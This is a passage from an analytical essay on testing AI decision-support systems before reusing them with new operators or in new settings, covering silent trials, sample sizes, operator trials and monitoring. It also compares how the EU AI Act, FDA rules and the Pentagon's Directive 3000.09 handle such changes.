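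Many facts in a plan are puzzles that can be solved, even if the enemy's intentions are a mystery. The building in Minab was either a school or a naval facility, and someone could have found out which before the strike. Pfaff accepts reliability as a standard for such descriptions, but users can easily lose track of which is which when a single screen combines records, predictions and recommendations. He compares a good command system to a predator, which survives without catching everything it chases. A staff can likewise recover from many failed plans, but it cannot undo a strike on the wrong building.

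## How to test a system for a setting it was not built for

An institution that wants to use a decision support system outside its intended context can test it in six steps. The early steps are inexpensive and don't expose anyone to the system's mistakes, but only the later steps measure how operators respond to its advice.

| Test | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Written description of the new context | Nothing yet, but it settles what to measure | The size of any problem |
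| Run on past local cases | Accuracy of the advice (q) on stored data | Faults in live data, operators' reactions |
| Silent running on live cases | Accuracy of the advice on live data, number of alerts | Operators' reactions |
| Trial with local operators | Decisions after right advice (a) and wrong advice (b) | Real workload and consequences |
| Staged or randomised introduction | Benefit over working without the system | Rare harms, later changes |
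| Monitoring | Changes after launch | Often, the cause of a change |

Few systems go through all six. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration to a registered prospective trial.

### A written description of the new context

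Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) call the first step context specification (*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*). A team talks to the people who will use the system, oversee it or be affected by it, and reads the institution's policies and logs. It then writes a "Context Brief", which describes the workflow, the constraints and incentives, and the decisions the tests must inform, such as whether to start a pilot. In the brief, the team also restates each vague concern as something evaluators can observe, and lists what it has only assumed.

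In their example, a publicly owned railway wants software to rank applicants for a safety-critical job. Staff ask whether the tool will save time or create rework, whether colleagues will rely on it and lose skills, and whether it will shift liability to frontline workers. The team also records how the ranking could affect a decision. A recruiter short of time may read only the top applications, so a good candidate further down could lose out without anyone rejecting them. An accuracy score for the ranking would not reveal this, so the brief separates questions that evaluators can answer by examining the software's outputs from those that require watching people at work.

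Documents rarely mention informal workarounds or time pressure, so the team has to ask staff about them. Before anyone installed the eye software in Thailand, nurses could have told such a team that they could not darken some rooms. At CENTCOM, a brief could have listed "Maven will flag old intelligence" as an assumption to check. But the railway example is only an illustration, so it cannot show whether institutions that write a brief make better choices.

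### Past cases and silent running

Next, the institution runs the system on past local cases with known outcomes. This can quickly expose large differences in patients or definitions, as it did for Epic's sepsis model. But stored records can differ from what the system would have received at the time. For example, they may include a blood result that reached the ward after the doctor had to decide.

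In silent running, the system scores live cases and researchers save the results, but operators do not see them. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial" as other names for this method. It describes the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in knowledge about medical AI.

In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues describe a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants' swollen kidneys will need surgery. On a random fifth of the stored images, its AUROC was 0.90. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, the AUROC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

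The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team converted the new images to JPEG before the model read them, the AUROC rose to 0.85. The team then retrained the model on the silent-trial data and ran a second silent trial on new images, in which the AUROC was 0.91. They needed the second trial because the first was no longer an independent test once they had used it to improve the model.

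A second example is software that looks for side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports its F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The software scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects in 263 stored notes, but 0.72 in 884 notes during three months of silent running. The lower figure also covers judgements about the cause of a side effect and how certain the clinician was, but the software had scored at least 0.92 on those in the stored notes too, so part of the fall is probably real. The researchers attribute the fall to changes in patients and in how clinicians wrote their notes.

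Silent running can't measure a or b, because operators never see the advice. For the same reason, it measures accuracy more cleanly than the institution can after launch. A visible alert may prompt treatment that prevents the outcome it predicted, and the alert then looks false. *AI as an intervention* suggests that a silent trial can measure an early outcome correlated with the one that matters, which would shorten the wait for results.

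### How many cases a test needs

Sensitivity is measured only on true cases, so how long a test takes depends on how often they occur. As in the tuberculosis calculation, estimating a sensitivity near 90% to within five percentage points takes 139 true cases.

Dividing 139 by the base rate gives the number of patients: about 2,000 at a base rate of 7% and about 7,000 at 2%. For a sense of scale, *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes six months of silent running in the heart services of a London children's hospital, which covered 1,052 admissions. The table shows how long a test would take at that pace:

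| Base rate | Patients for a margin of 5 points | Time | Patients for a margin of 10 points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 695 | 4 months | 175 | 1 month |
| 7% | About 2,000 | 11 months | 500 | 3 months |
| 2% | About 7,000 | 3 years 4 months | 1,750 | 10 months |
| 0.5% | About 28,000 | 13 years | 7,000 | 3 years 4 months |

A small institution can estimate how many false alerts its staff would face much sooner than it can estimate how many cases the system would miss. If it tests the system on 500 patients at a base rate of 2%, about 490 will not have the condition, which is enough to estimate a specificity near 90% to within three points. Only about ten will have the condition, which leaves a margin of error of nearly 20 points on sensitivity. Missed cases are also the errors that staff are least likely to notice later.

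Repeated measurements of the same person add less information than measurements of new people. The first silent trial of the kidney model had 136 images of obstructed kidneys, close to the required 139, but they came from only 45 children. If the model tended to be either right or wrong on all of a child's images, the margin of error on its sensitivity would be closer to nine percentage points than five.

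In war, the true cases may be even fewer, as with the nine missiles Patriot engaged in 2003. A system that engaged only 72% of missiles would still have a one-in-20 chance of engaging all nine (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect record in a short war is weak evidence of high sensitivity. The 41,000 coalition sorties provided much more evidence about false alarms, but only for that mix of aircraft, radars and routes, which may differ in the next war.

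Armed services therefore depend on exercises and simulation. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a think-tank study of how the Pentagon tests AI, recommends that it give testers common, validated simulation tools, possibly with shared models of threats. The study also recommends that testers and operators help choose the performance measures, because technical scores may not match performance in operations. A simulator could produce 139 missile attacks in a day, but the result would depend on whether the simulated missiles and aircraft behave like real ones. The simulation should also include long periods with only friendly aircraft, or crews will learn that most alarms are real.

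### Trials with local operators

In the fourth step, the institution's own operators work through realistic cases with the system's advice, some of it wrong, while a comparison group works without it. Mistakes the system made during silent running are a good source of wrong advice, because invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The system should have failed to raise an alert in some of the cases, or the trial can't measure errors of omission.

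The institution can calculate a pass mark before the trial starts. Suppose its staff are right 85% of the time without the system, the local advice is right 80% of the time, and staff decide correctly in 95% of cases with right advice. To do as well with the system as without it, they need:

b = (0.85 − 0.80 × 0.95) / 0.20 = 0.45

If staff decide correctly in fewer than 45% of cases with wrong advice, the system does harm. Estimating this rate to within ten points, when it is near 45%, takes about 96 decisions with wrong advice. If 20% of the advice is wrong, the trial needs 480 decisions in total, or 40 from each of 12 operators. In practice it would need more, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Making half the advice wrong would reduce the total to 192, but operators who see so many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

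Much of the existing research used less realistic conditions. In 45% of the studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, the task was not relevant to the participants' expertise, and in about a third, researchers simulated the AI. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers mostly measured users' perceptions and attitudes, such as trust. A survey of whether nurses trust an alert does not measure whether they make the right decision after seeing it.

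Agreement between operators is another poor substitute for accuracy, because people who follow the same advice will agree with each other even when it is wrong. In the last phase of Gallifant and colleagues' study, 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the software's labels. With the labels, their median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and their agreement on the severity of current side effects rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the accuracy of their severity grades showed no clear gain, improving for eight participants and worsening for six. Complete matches with the correct labels did become more common, though the confidence interval only just excluded no effect.

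In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) criticise experiments that reduce clinical work to accepting or rejecting advice. A doctor may follow only part of a recommendation. A wrong diagnosis from the software may still prompt a test that leads to better care. Advice that helps in an experiment may be useless on the ward if it arrives after the doctor has placed the order. Clinicians may also find uses that the experiment does not measure, such as showing a patient the software's explanation.

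The criticism is strongest for systems that give complex advice. Kenyan clinical officers partly followed more than half of AI Consult's red alerts, and a measure that allowed only "accepted" or "rejected" would have misdescribed those decisions. The criticism matters less for a Patriot crew, who must either fire or hold fire. Sivaraman and colleagues would keep such experiments but make them more realistic, for example by having radiologists write a diagnosis in their own words, as they do for a real patient.

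Grading the operator's final action, instead of their agreement with the software, addresses much of the criticism. a and b keep their meaning as long as independent experts can judge whether the action was right, though paying those experts makes the trial more expensive. Sivaraman and colleagues also warn against assuming that results for one role, such as an alert, will apply to another, such as a reference manual. A hospital that turns an alert into a second opinion would need a new trial even if its staff and patients stayed the same.

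### Staged or randomised introduction

A system that passes these tests can begin to influence real decisions in part of the institution. A hospital with eight wards could introduce it in one ward each month, in random order. Some wards would then be using the system while others worked without it, so a change in season or workload would affect both groups. A simple comparison of results before and after the launch does not separate such changes from the system's effect, as the Polish colonoscopy study showed. Assigning whole wards is safer than assigning individual doctors, because doctors share what they learn.

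Few institutions are large enough to measure a system's effect on the outcomes that matter most. Even the AI Consult trial was far too small to detect a modest effect on deaths. A single hospital can measure more common results, such as time to treatment, but a system may improve these without helping patients recover.

Institutions will want to use results from trials run elsewhere. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of users, task, organisation and model. It also recommends that researchers state which populations and settings their findings should apply to, and what further evidence would justify extending them to others.

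### Applying a trial's result to different operators

Pearl and Bareinboim developed a formal theory of transportability, which sets out when researchers can apply an experiment's result to a new population without repeating the experiment. In *External Validity* (2014), they complain that researchers list "threats" to generalisation in public but make their assumptions in private, because an explicit assumption invites criticism. They want researchers to state the assumptions that would justify using the result elsewhere. Researchers using their method draw a diagram of causes and effects, mark where the two populations differ, and derive whether the result can be applied to the new population and what extra data that would take. Some differences between the populations make this impossible.

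In the simplest case, the system helps some groups of operators more than others, and the new institution has a different mix of those groups. The expected gain is the average of the gains in each group, weighted by the new institution's mix:

gain in the new setting = sum over groups of (share of decisions in the new setting × gain in that group)

Suppose a trial finds that a tool raises novices' accuracy by ten percentage points and leaves experts' accuracy unchanged. Where novices make 80% of the decisions, the average gain is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points. Where they make 20%, it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 points. Each group should be weighted by its share of decisions, not its share of staff, because a few novices on night shifts may handle many of the cases.

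This calculation assumes that the gain within each group stays the same, but that gain can change even if the novices are equally skilled. Suppose they are right 70% of the time on their own and follow every piece of advice. They gain ten points if the advice is right 80% of the time, but lose five if it is right only 65% of the time. The institution with 20% novices would then lose one point instead of gaining two.

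The assumption can also fail because a group's name means different things in different places. A novice may have a supervisor in a teaching hospital but be the only clinician on duty in a rural clinic. Protocol matters too, since Penda's clinical officers appeared to benefit more from the same model once managers began coaching them. Researchers also may not know which groups to use, as with the radiologists whose experience did not predict their benefit from AI. If a trial included no nurses, researchers have no estimate of nurses' gain to put into the formula.

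Researchers can make the assumption more plausible by dividing operators into narrower groups, for example by both experience and supervision. But each group would then contain fewer people, so the estimate of its gain would be less certain. The fourth step checks the assumption with fewer resources than a new outcome trial, by testing whether local novices respond to right and wrong advice as the original novices did.

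### Monitoring and a rule for stopping

A system that passes every test can still perform worse later. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a model that learned to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as loss of smell, which could become less common among patients as the virus mutated.

An institution needs to decide in advance what result would make it pause the system. Suppose sensitivity was 90% at launch, and the hospital regularly checks the latest 50 true cases. It should expect about five misses. If it pauses the system after ten or more, the rule works as follows:

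| True sensitivity | Chance that a check pauses the system |
|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 2% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 75% | 84% |

A rule to pause the system after eight misses would detect a fall to 80% in about four checks out of five, but it would also pause a sound system in about one check out of eight. The choice of threshold depends on whether a missed case does more harm than a period without the system.

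At a base rate of 2%, a hospital with 2,100 patients a year would take about 14 months to collect 50 true cases. It also needs faster warning signs, such as the number of alerts per 100 patients or the share of records with missing data. Counting alerts would have exposed the kidney model's format problem within days, because the model flagged everyone. A rise in alerts is a reason to check the model, but staff can't tell from the count alone whether the extra alerts are correct.

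El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found only 18 studies for *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, their review of how clinical AI performs after development. Few of these studies monitored systems in live use, and the live evidence came mainly from radiology and richer countries. Institutions could act on monitoring more easily when they had linked it to corrective steps and clear governance. A stopping rule should therefore specify who can switch the system off and how staff will work without it, and those staff must still have the skills to do so.

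### Models that generalise or repeated local tests

Researchers disagree about how much of this testing each institution should do itself. Medical researchers have traditionally relied on external validation, which tests a model on data from places or patients that its developers did not use. A model that passes this test on one or a few datasets often gains a reputation for being reliable everywhere.

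Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, propose replacing external validation with recurring local validation. Each hospital would test the model on its own past data, run it without using its predictions in care, adjust it based on the results, and keep testing it after launch. They argue that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they represent the patients who will be affected. Many models also use information about how a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order. They would question how a model that predicts readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

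In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) also argue that a good result from a one-off test at one site is not enough, because patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time.

In a longer preprint, *All models are local* (2023), Youssef and colleagues argue against relying on a test from a similar hospital. They point out that nobody has a validated measure of similarity between populations, and that two hospitals with similar patients may have different equipment and workflows. The sepsis results support them, because the sepsis rate explained little of the difference in performance between seven of the nine hospitals in one network.

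Developers still have good reason to seek models that generalise. A model that has only learned local habits can pass a local test. For example, a sepsis model may rely on doctors' antibiotic orders. Testing it at hospitals with different prescribing habits is more likely to expose the problem. Developers could also leave out such inputs, which might reduce accuracy at the original hospital but make the model safer to use elsewhere.

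Another objection to testing everywhere is the staff time it requires. The software can score patients automatically, but someone has to establish which of them had the condition. In the study by Gallifant and colleagues, staff took about seven minutes to review a note by hand. At that pace, 2,000 patients with one note each would take one person six working weeks, and 7,000 would take about five months. A hospital can reduce the work by checking every alert but only a random sample of the other patients, though a small sample may contain few missed cases. Adjusting the model locally adds to the work, because the hospital then needs new cases to test the adjusted version.

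Hospitals could pool their test results. Five hospitals with 28 true cases each would have 140 between them, enough to estimate an average sensitivity near 90% to within five points. Each hospital alone would have a margin of error of about 11 points. But the average could hide a serious local failure. If sensitivity were 95% at four of the hospitals and 70% at the fifth, the pooled result would still be 90%. The hospitals should therefore report each site's result beside the average. They should also agree on one definition of a true case.

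Youssef and colleagues have good reason to call external validation insufficient. They also suggest in their preprint that it may not be necessary, which is less convincing. A hospital has to choose which products are worth testing locally, and results from many other hospitals are its best guide. A hospital with only 28 true cases depends on those results even more, because it would probably notice if the product's sensitivity there were 70% instead of 90%, but it could not reliably detect a fall to 85%.

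## What law and military policy require when the use changes

A hospital can move an AI tool from specialists to nurses by rewriting its protocol, without altering the software. The EU's AI Act, the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons all call for systems that suit their users, but none plainly requires a new test every time a system passes to different users.

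Suppose a company develops software to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, tests it with radiologists and sells it for their use. A hospital with no radiologist on duty at night then lets emergency nurses act on the results. If the patients and X-ray machines stay the same, the accuracy of the software's advice, q, does too, but the nurses may be worse at catching wrong advice. If q is 0.9 and both groups decide correctly in 95% of cases when the advice is right, radiologists who catch 60% of the software's errors would be right in 91.5% of all cases, and nurses who catch 20% would be right in 87.5%. The nurses might still do far better than they would without the software, so the hospital may have made a good decision, but the company's test with radiologists can't show whether it did.

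### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, as well as tools that triage emergency patients or rank job applicants. Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the institution that uses it.

The provider defines the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use, in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. It must test the system against measures and thresholds that suit this purpose. It must also assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. Many hospitals lack radiologists at night, so the provider of the X-ray software could reasonably have foreseen that nurses would use it. The provider might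 test the software with nurses, offer them training or warn hospitals against the practice.

The instructions must state how accurate the system is, which circumstances could make it risky and how people should oversee it. The provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. Even with a good design, a nurse with six other patients may not have time for this oversight.

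The deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must check that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose. It must also monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think that it creates a serious risk even when used as instructed. The Act does not require the deployer to run a trial with its own operators, although a hospital would struggle to show that its nurses were competent without some evidence.

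Before first using certain systems, including those that triage emergency patients, public bodies must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and describe how human oversight will work. They must update the assessment if any of this changes. A public hospital that passed its triage tool to junior staff would probably have to revise its assessment, but it would not have to measure the staff's decisions.

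### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. A hospital that used a general chatbot to triage emergency patients could therefore become a provider. It would then need its own risk management, technical documents and conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The original provider must normally supply the information needed for this, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

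The nurses' use of the X-ray software is a harder case, because the software was already high-risk. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change to the system that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Since the intended purpose includes the conditions of use, new users might be enough to alter it. But the hospital has changed its staffing and not the system, so the definition does not seem to apply. If so, the hospital has broken the instructions without becoming a provider, and nobody has to repeat the assessment.

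### Later dates and the military exclusion

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that the regulation postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, the X-ray software comes under the EU's existing medical device law.

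The duties will generally not apply to systems already on the market when they take effect, unless a system's design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change. Giving an old system to new operators does not change its design, so a private hospital that bought the X-ray software before the duties took effect could give it to nurses in 2029 without the Act's high-risk rules applying.

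The Act does not cover AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or uses it. Because this exclusion depends on the use, the same software can become subject to the Act or exempt from it when its use changes. If a civilian ambulance service adopted an army's software for sorting casualties, the Act could apply to it. An army that took over a civilian hospital's tool for purely military work would have no duties under the Act for that use.

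### Intended use in American medical device law

The FDA supervises the companies that sell medical devices far more closely than the hospitals that use them. A device's intended use depends on what the company means it to do, as shown by its labelling, advertising and conduct. A company that wanted to market the X-ray software to nurses would probably need a new clearance, because a major change in intended use requires one. A hospital that decided on its own to give the software to nurses would not need one, because federal law generally lets clinicians use a legally marketed device in ways the label does not mention.

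If the company knows that hospitals are doing this, that knowledge alone does not give the device a new intended use under FDA's regulations. In Europe, the same knowledge would make the misuse foreseeable, and the provider would have to address its risks.

FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends that companies test devices with people who represent the intended users, in realistic conditions. It suggests at least 15 people from each user group, and radiologists and emergency nurses would normally be separate groups. Such a test can expose a confusing display, but it cannot measure how often people make rarer mistakes. If one nurse in ten misreads a certain result, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 will do so in the test. If one in 100 does, the chance is only 14%. For software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, FDA also recommends comparing how well readers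 perform with and without it, which comes much closer to measuring reliability in use.

American hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, including through user error. Hospitals file these reports only after someone has been harmed, and staff may not suspect the software when a nurse has wrongly trusted a normal result.

### Decision support that FDA does not regulate

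Congress exempted some decision support from device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, the exemption has four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
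- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

The X-ray software fails the first criterion, so it is a device. Software that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's notes could qualify for the exemption. But tools for patients and caregivers are generally devices, as the CITI Program points out, so the same software could lose the exemption if its maker sold it to the public instead of to doctors.

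The law draws no such line between a specialist and a newly qualified nurse, although the fourth criterion might seem to. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the criterion, which requires that the professional not be meant to "rely primarily" on a recommendation. An infectious disease specialist can probably check the reasons for choosing an antibiotic, while a new nurse may have to take them on trust, but the criterion concerns what the company intends. The law exempts the software on the assumption that its users will catch wrong advice, but doesn't require anyone to measure whether they do.

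The 2022 version of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance favoured software that gave professionals several options. Under the 2026 version, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the guidance's other criteria. Junior staff are less likely than specialists to think of alternatives that the software leaves out.

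FDA made the revision without asking for public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The next day, it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026). That guidance had advised companies to show that a product achieves its purpose in the target population and in the context of care. FDA can still demand evidence for the devices it reviews, but companies no longer have that general advice.

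### Operators and testing in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It requires realistic testing of both, including against adversaries who adapt. Its definition of a failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. The Patriot system's downing of the British Tornado in 2003 could therefore count as a failure, even if the software worked as programmed.

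The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained in a weapon's capabilities and doctrine, and to review that training periodically. They must also watch for changes in the weapon or its operational environment that call for more testing. Commanders must use each weapon consistently with its testing, operator training and doctrine, so giving one to untrained soldiers would breach the directive. The directive sets no minimum accuracy for operators and no number of test cases.

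Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. They need new approval if their algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, but a change of operators is not listed as a reason. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are supervised weapons that defend occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fall under the second exemption, so switching to a much less experienced crew would not trigger a senior review.

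### Software that only recommends targets

Directive 3000.09 covers software that advises a weapon's operator. Its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that identify targets, point them out to operators or rank them, so the directive covers a Patriot display even when the crew makes every decision to fire. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, it does not extend to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for commanders. On that reading, the Maven Smart System is outside the directive, although it can influence far more strikes than one Patriot battery.

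Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to make a named person accountable for each engagement that involves such software, and to require operators to review every AI-generated target at each stage. Accountability would give that person a strong reason to be careful, but the pace the Army wants for Maven would leave little time to do so. They also propose training operators and the commanders who rely on the software's output, which would help only if the training taught people to recognise the software's mistakes.

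CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. This would bring targeting software under the directive's rules on testing and training. The Pentagon would then have to decide where the chain begins. If it left out the target database, the rules would not cover outdated records like the one that reportedly led to the strike on the school in Minab.

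On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon had not published an update by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text still stands. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. This seems inconsistent with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which can engage targets without further human action.

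### Military test rules and the push for reuse

The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous ones, so it can apply to software that only advises. US law defines an operational test as one that determines whether equipment is suitable for combat use by "typical military users". Hand-picked experts would not meet that description. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on testing systems during development. But these texts mainly concern the purchase of new systems, and a unit that receives the software years later may never take part in a test.

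Follow-up seems uneven. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts.

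The Pentagon is making it easier to move systems between units. A September 2026 instruction makes reuse across the department the default for software, ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports. A counter-drone memo from the same month bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system and use case unless a material change creates a new risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, approvers must also reuse other services' test results to speed up approvals for commanders facing the same threat. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November, Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

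Reusing test results makes sense when checking whether a radar interferes with a radio, because the answer does not depend on who is on duty. Reuse is riskier for identification, because a base beside a civilian airport could see hundreds of harmless aircraft for every hostile drone, while the unit that ran the original test saw mostly drones. Under the memo, delivering a system counts as success only if operators have the training to use it lawfully and safely. Approvers who follow this principle should treat untrained operators as a material change.

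Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers the Ministry of Defence's use of AI in general, not only in weapons. Issued by the ministry in November 2024, it requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to manage its risks from planning to retirement. If a targeting aid were passed to junior staff, a British officer would have clear grounds to ask for new evidence. However, JSP 936 is internal policy, so the ministry largely oversees its own compliance.

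### The same tool with less experienced operators

For a military version of the X-ray example, suppose an army tests a targeting aid with experienced analysts and then issues it to junior soldiers. The table shows how the three regimes would treat the change, once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply:

| | EU AI Act | FDA | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must anyone test the tool again? | Probably not, unless the hospital counts as a provider | Not if the hospital makes the change; probably if the company markets it to nurses | Not expressly, but the operators need training |
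| Who has duties? | The provider, for foreseeable misuse; the hospital, for instructions and competent staff | Mainly the company, for uses it intends | The armed service, for training and monitoring; the commander, for keeping to the tested use |
| Does it cover software that only advises? | Yes, if high-risk and not exclusively military | Yes, unless it meets all four criteria | Only as part of a weapon system |

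These rules address a change of setting more than a change of operators. If the targeting aid were part of a weapon and moved from desert to forest, the directive would require the service to consider further tests. Under the AI Act, a hospital with different patients would have to check whether its input data were still suitable. The FDA would still leave the matter largely to the hospital.

### Developers or deployers

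Developers know the software best and can spread the cost of a test over all their customers. They can also recruit patients from dozens of hospitals, and so find enough true cases much sooner than a small hospital could. Developers also choose their customers. If deployers alone were responsible, a developer could profit from selling to clinics that obviously had no specialists, and leave them to discover whether their staff could use the product.

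However, a developer cannot see who uses its system on a hospital's night shift. If it were liable for every use, it might print "for radiologists only" on the label, which would protect the company but give the hospital no information about how the system performs when nurses use it. The European rule on foreseeable misuse makes this tactic harder, while the American rule on intended use does much less to discourage it.

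Deployers control most of the factors that affect how operators respond to advice, including staffing, training and the time operators have. They are also the first to know when the use is about to change. Penda's managers in Kenya coached staff to act on more of the software's alerts, which the maker of the underlying model could not have done from outside.

The official who spoke to NOTUS said the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. That is reasonable only if operators and commanders know what the software can and cannot do. Some Central Command staff reportedly misunderstood what Maven would check, and blaming them or Palantir after the strike would have come too late to correct that. CNAS recommends that contracts require developers to share how they designed a system and which parts use AI, so that testers and users do not end up with "hidden AI".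 It also wants operators to work with developers early in a programme.

The fairest division of responsibility is for each party to test what it controls. Developers should test a product with every group of operators they sell it to, and publish separate results for cases where its advice was right and cases where it was wrong. An institution that wants other groups to use the product should test them first and tell the developer what it finds. Small institutions would need help, so developers could supply them with cases that have known answers, including some the software got wrong. A hospital could then test its nurses on these cases before any of them used the software on a patient.
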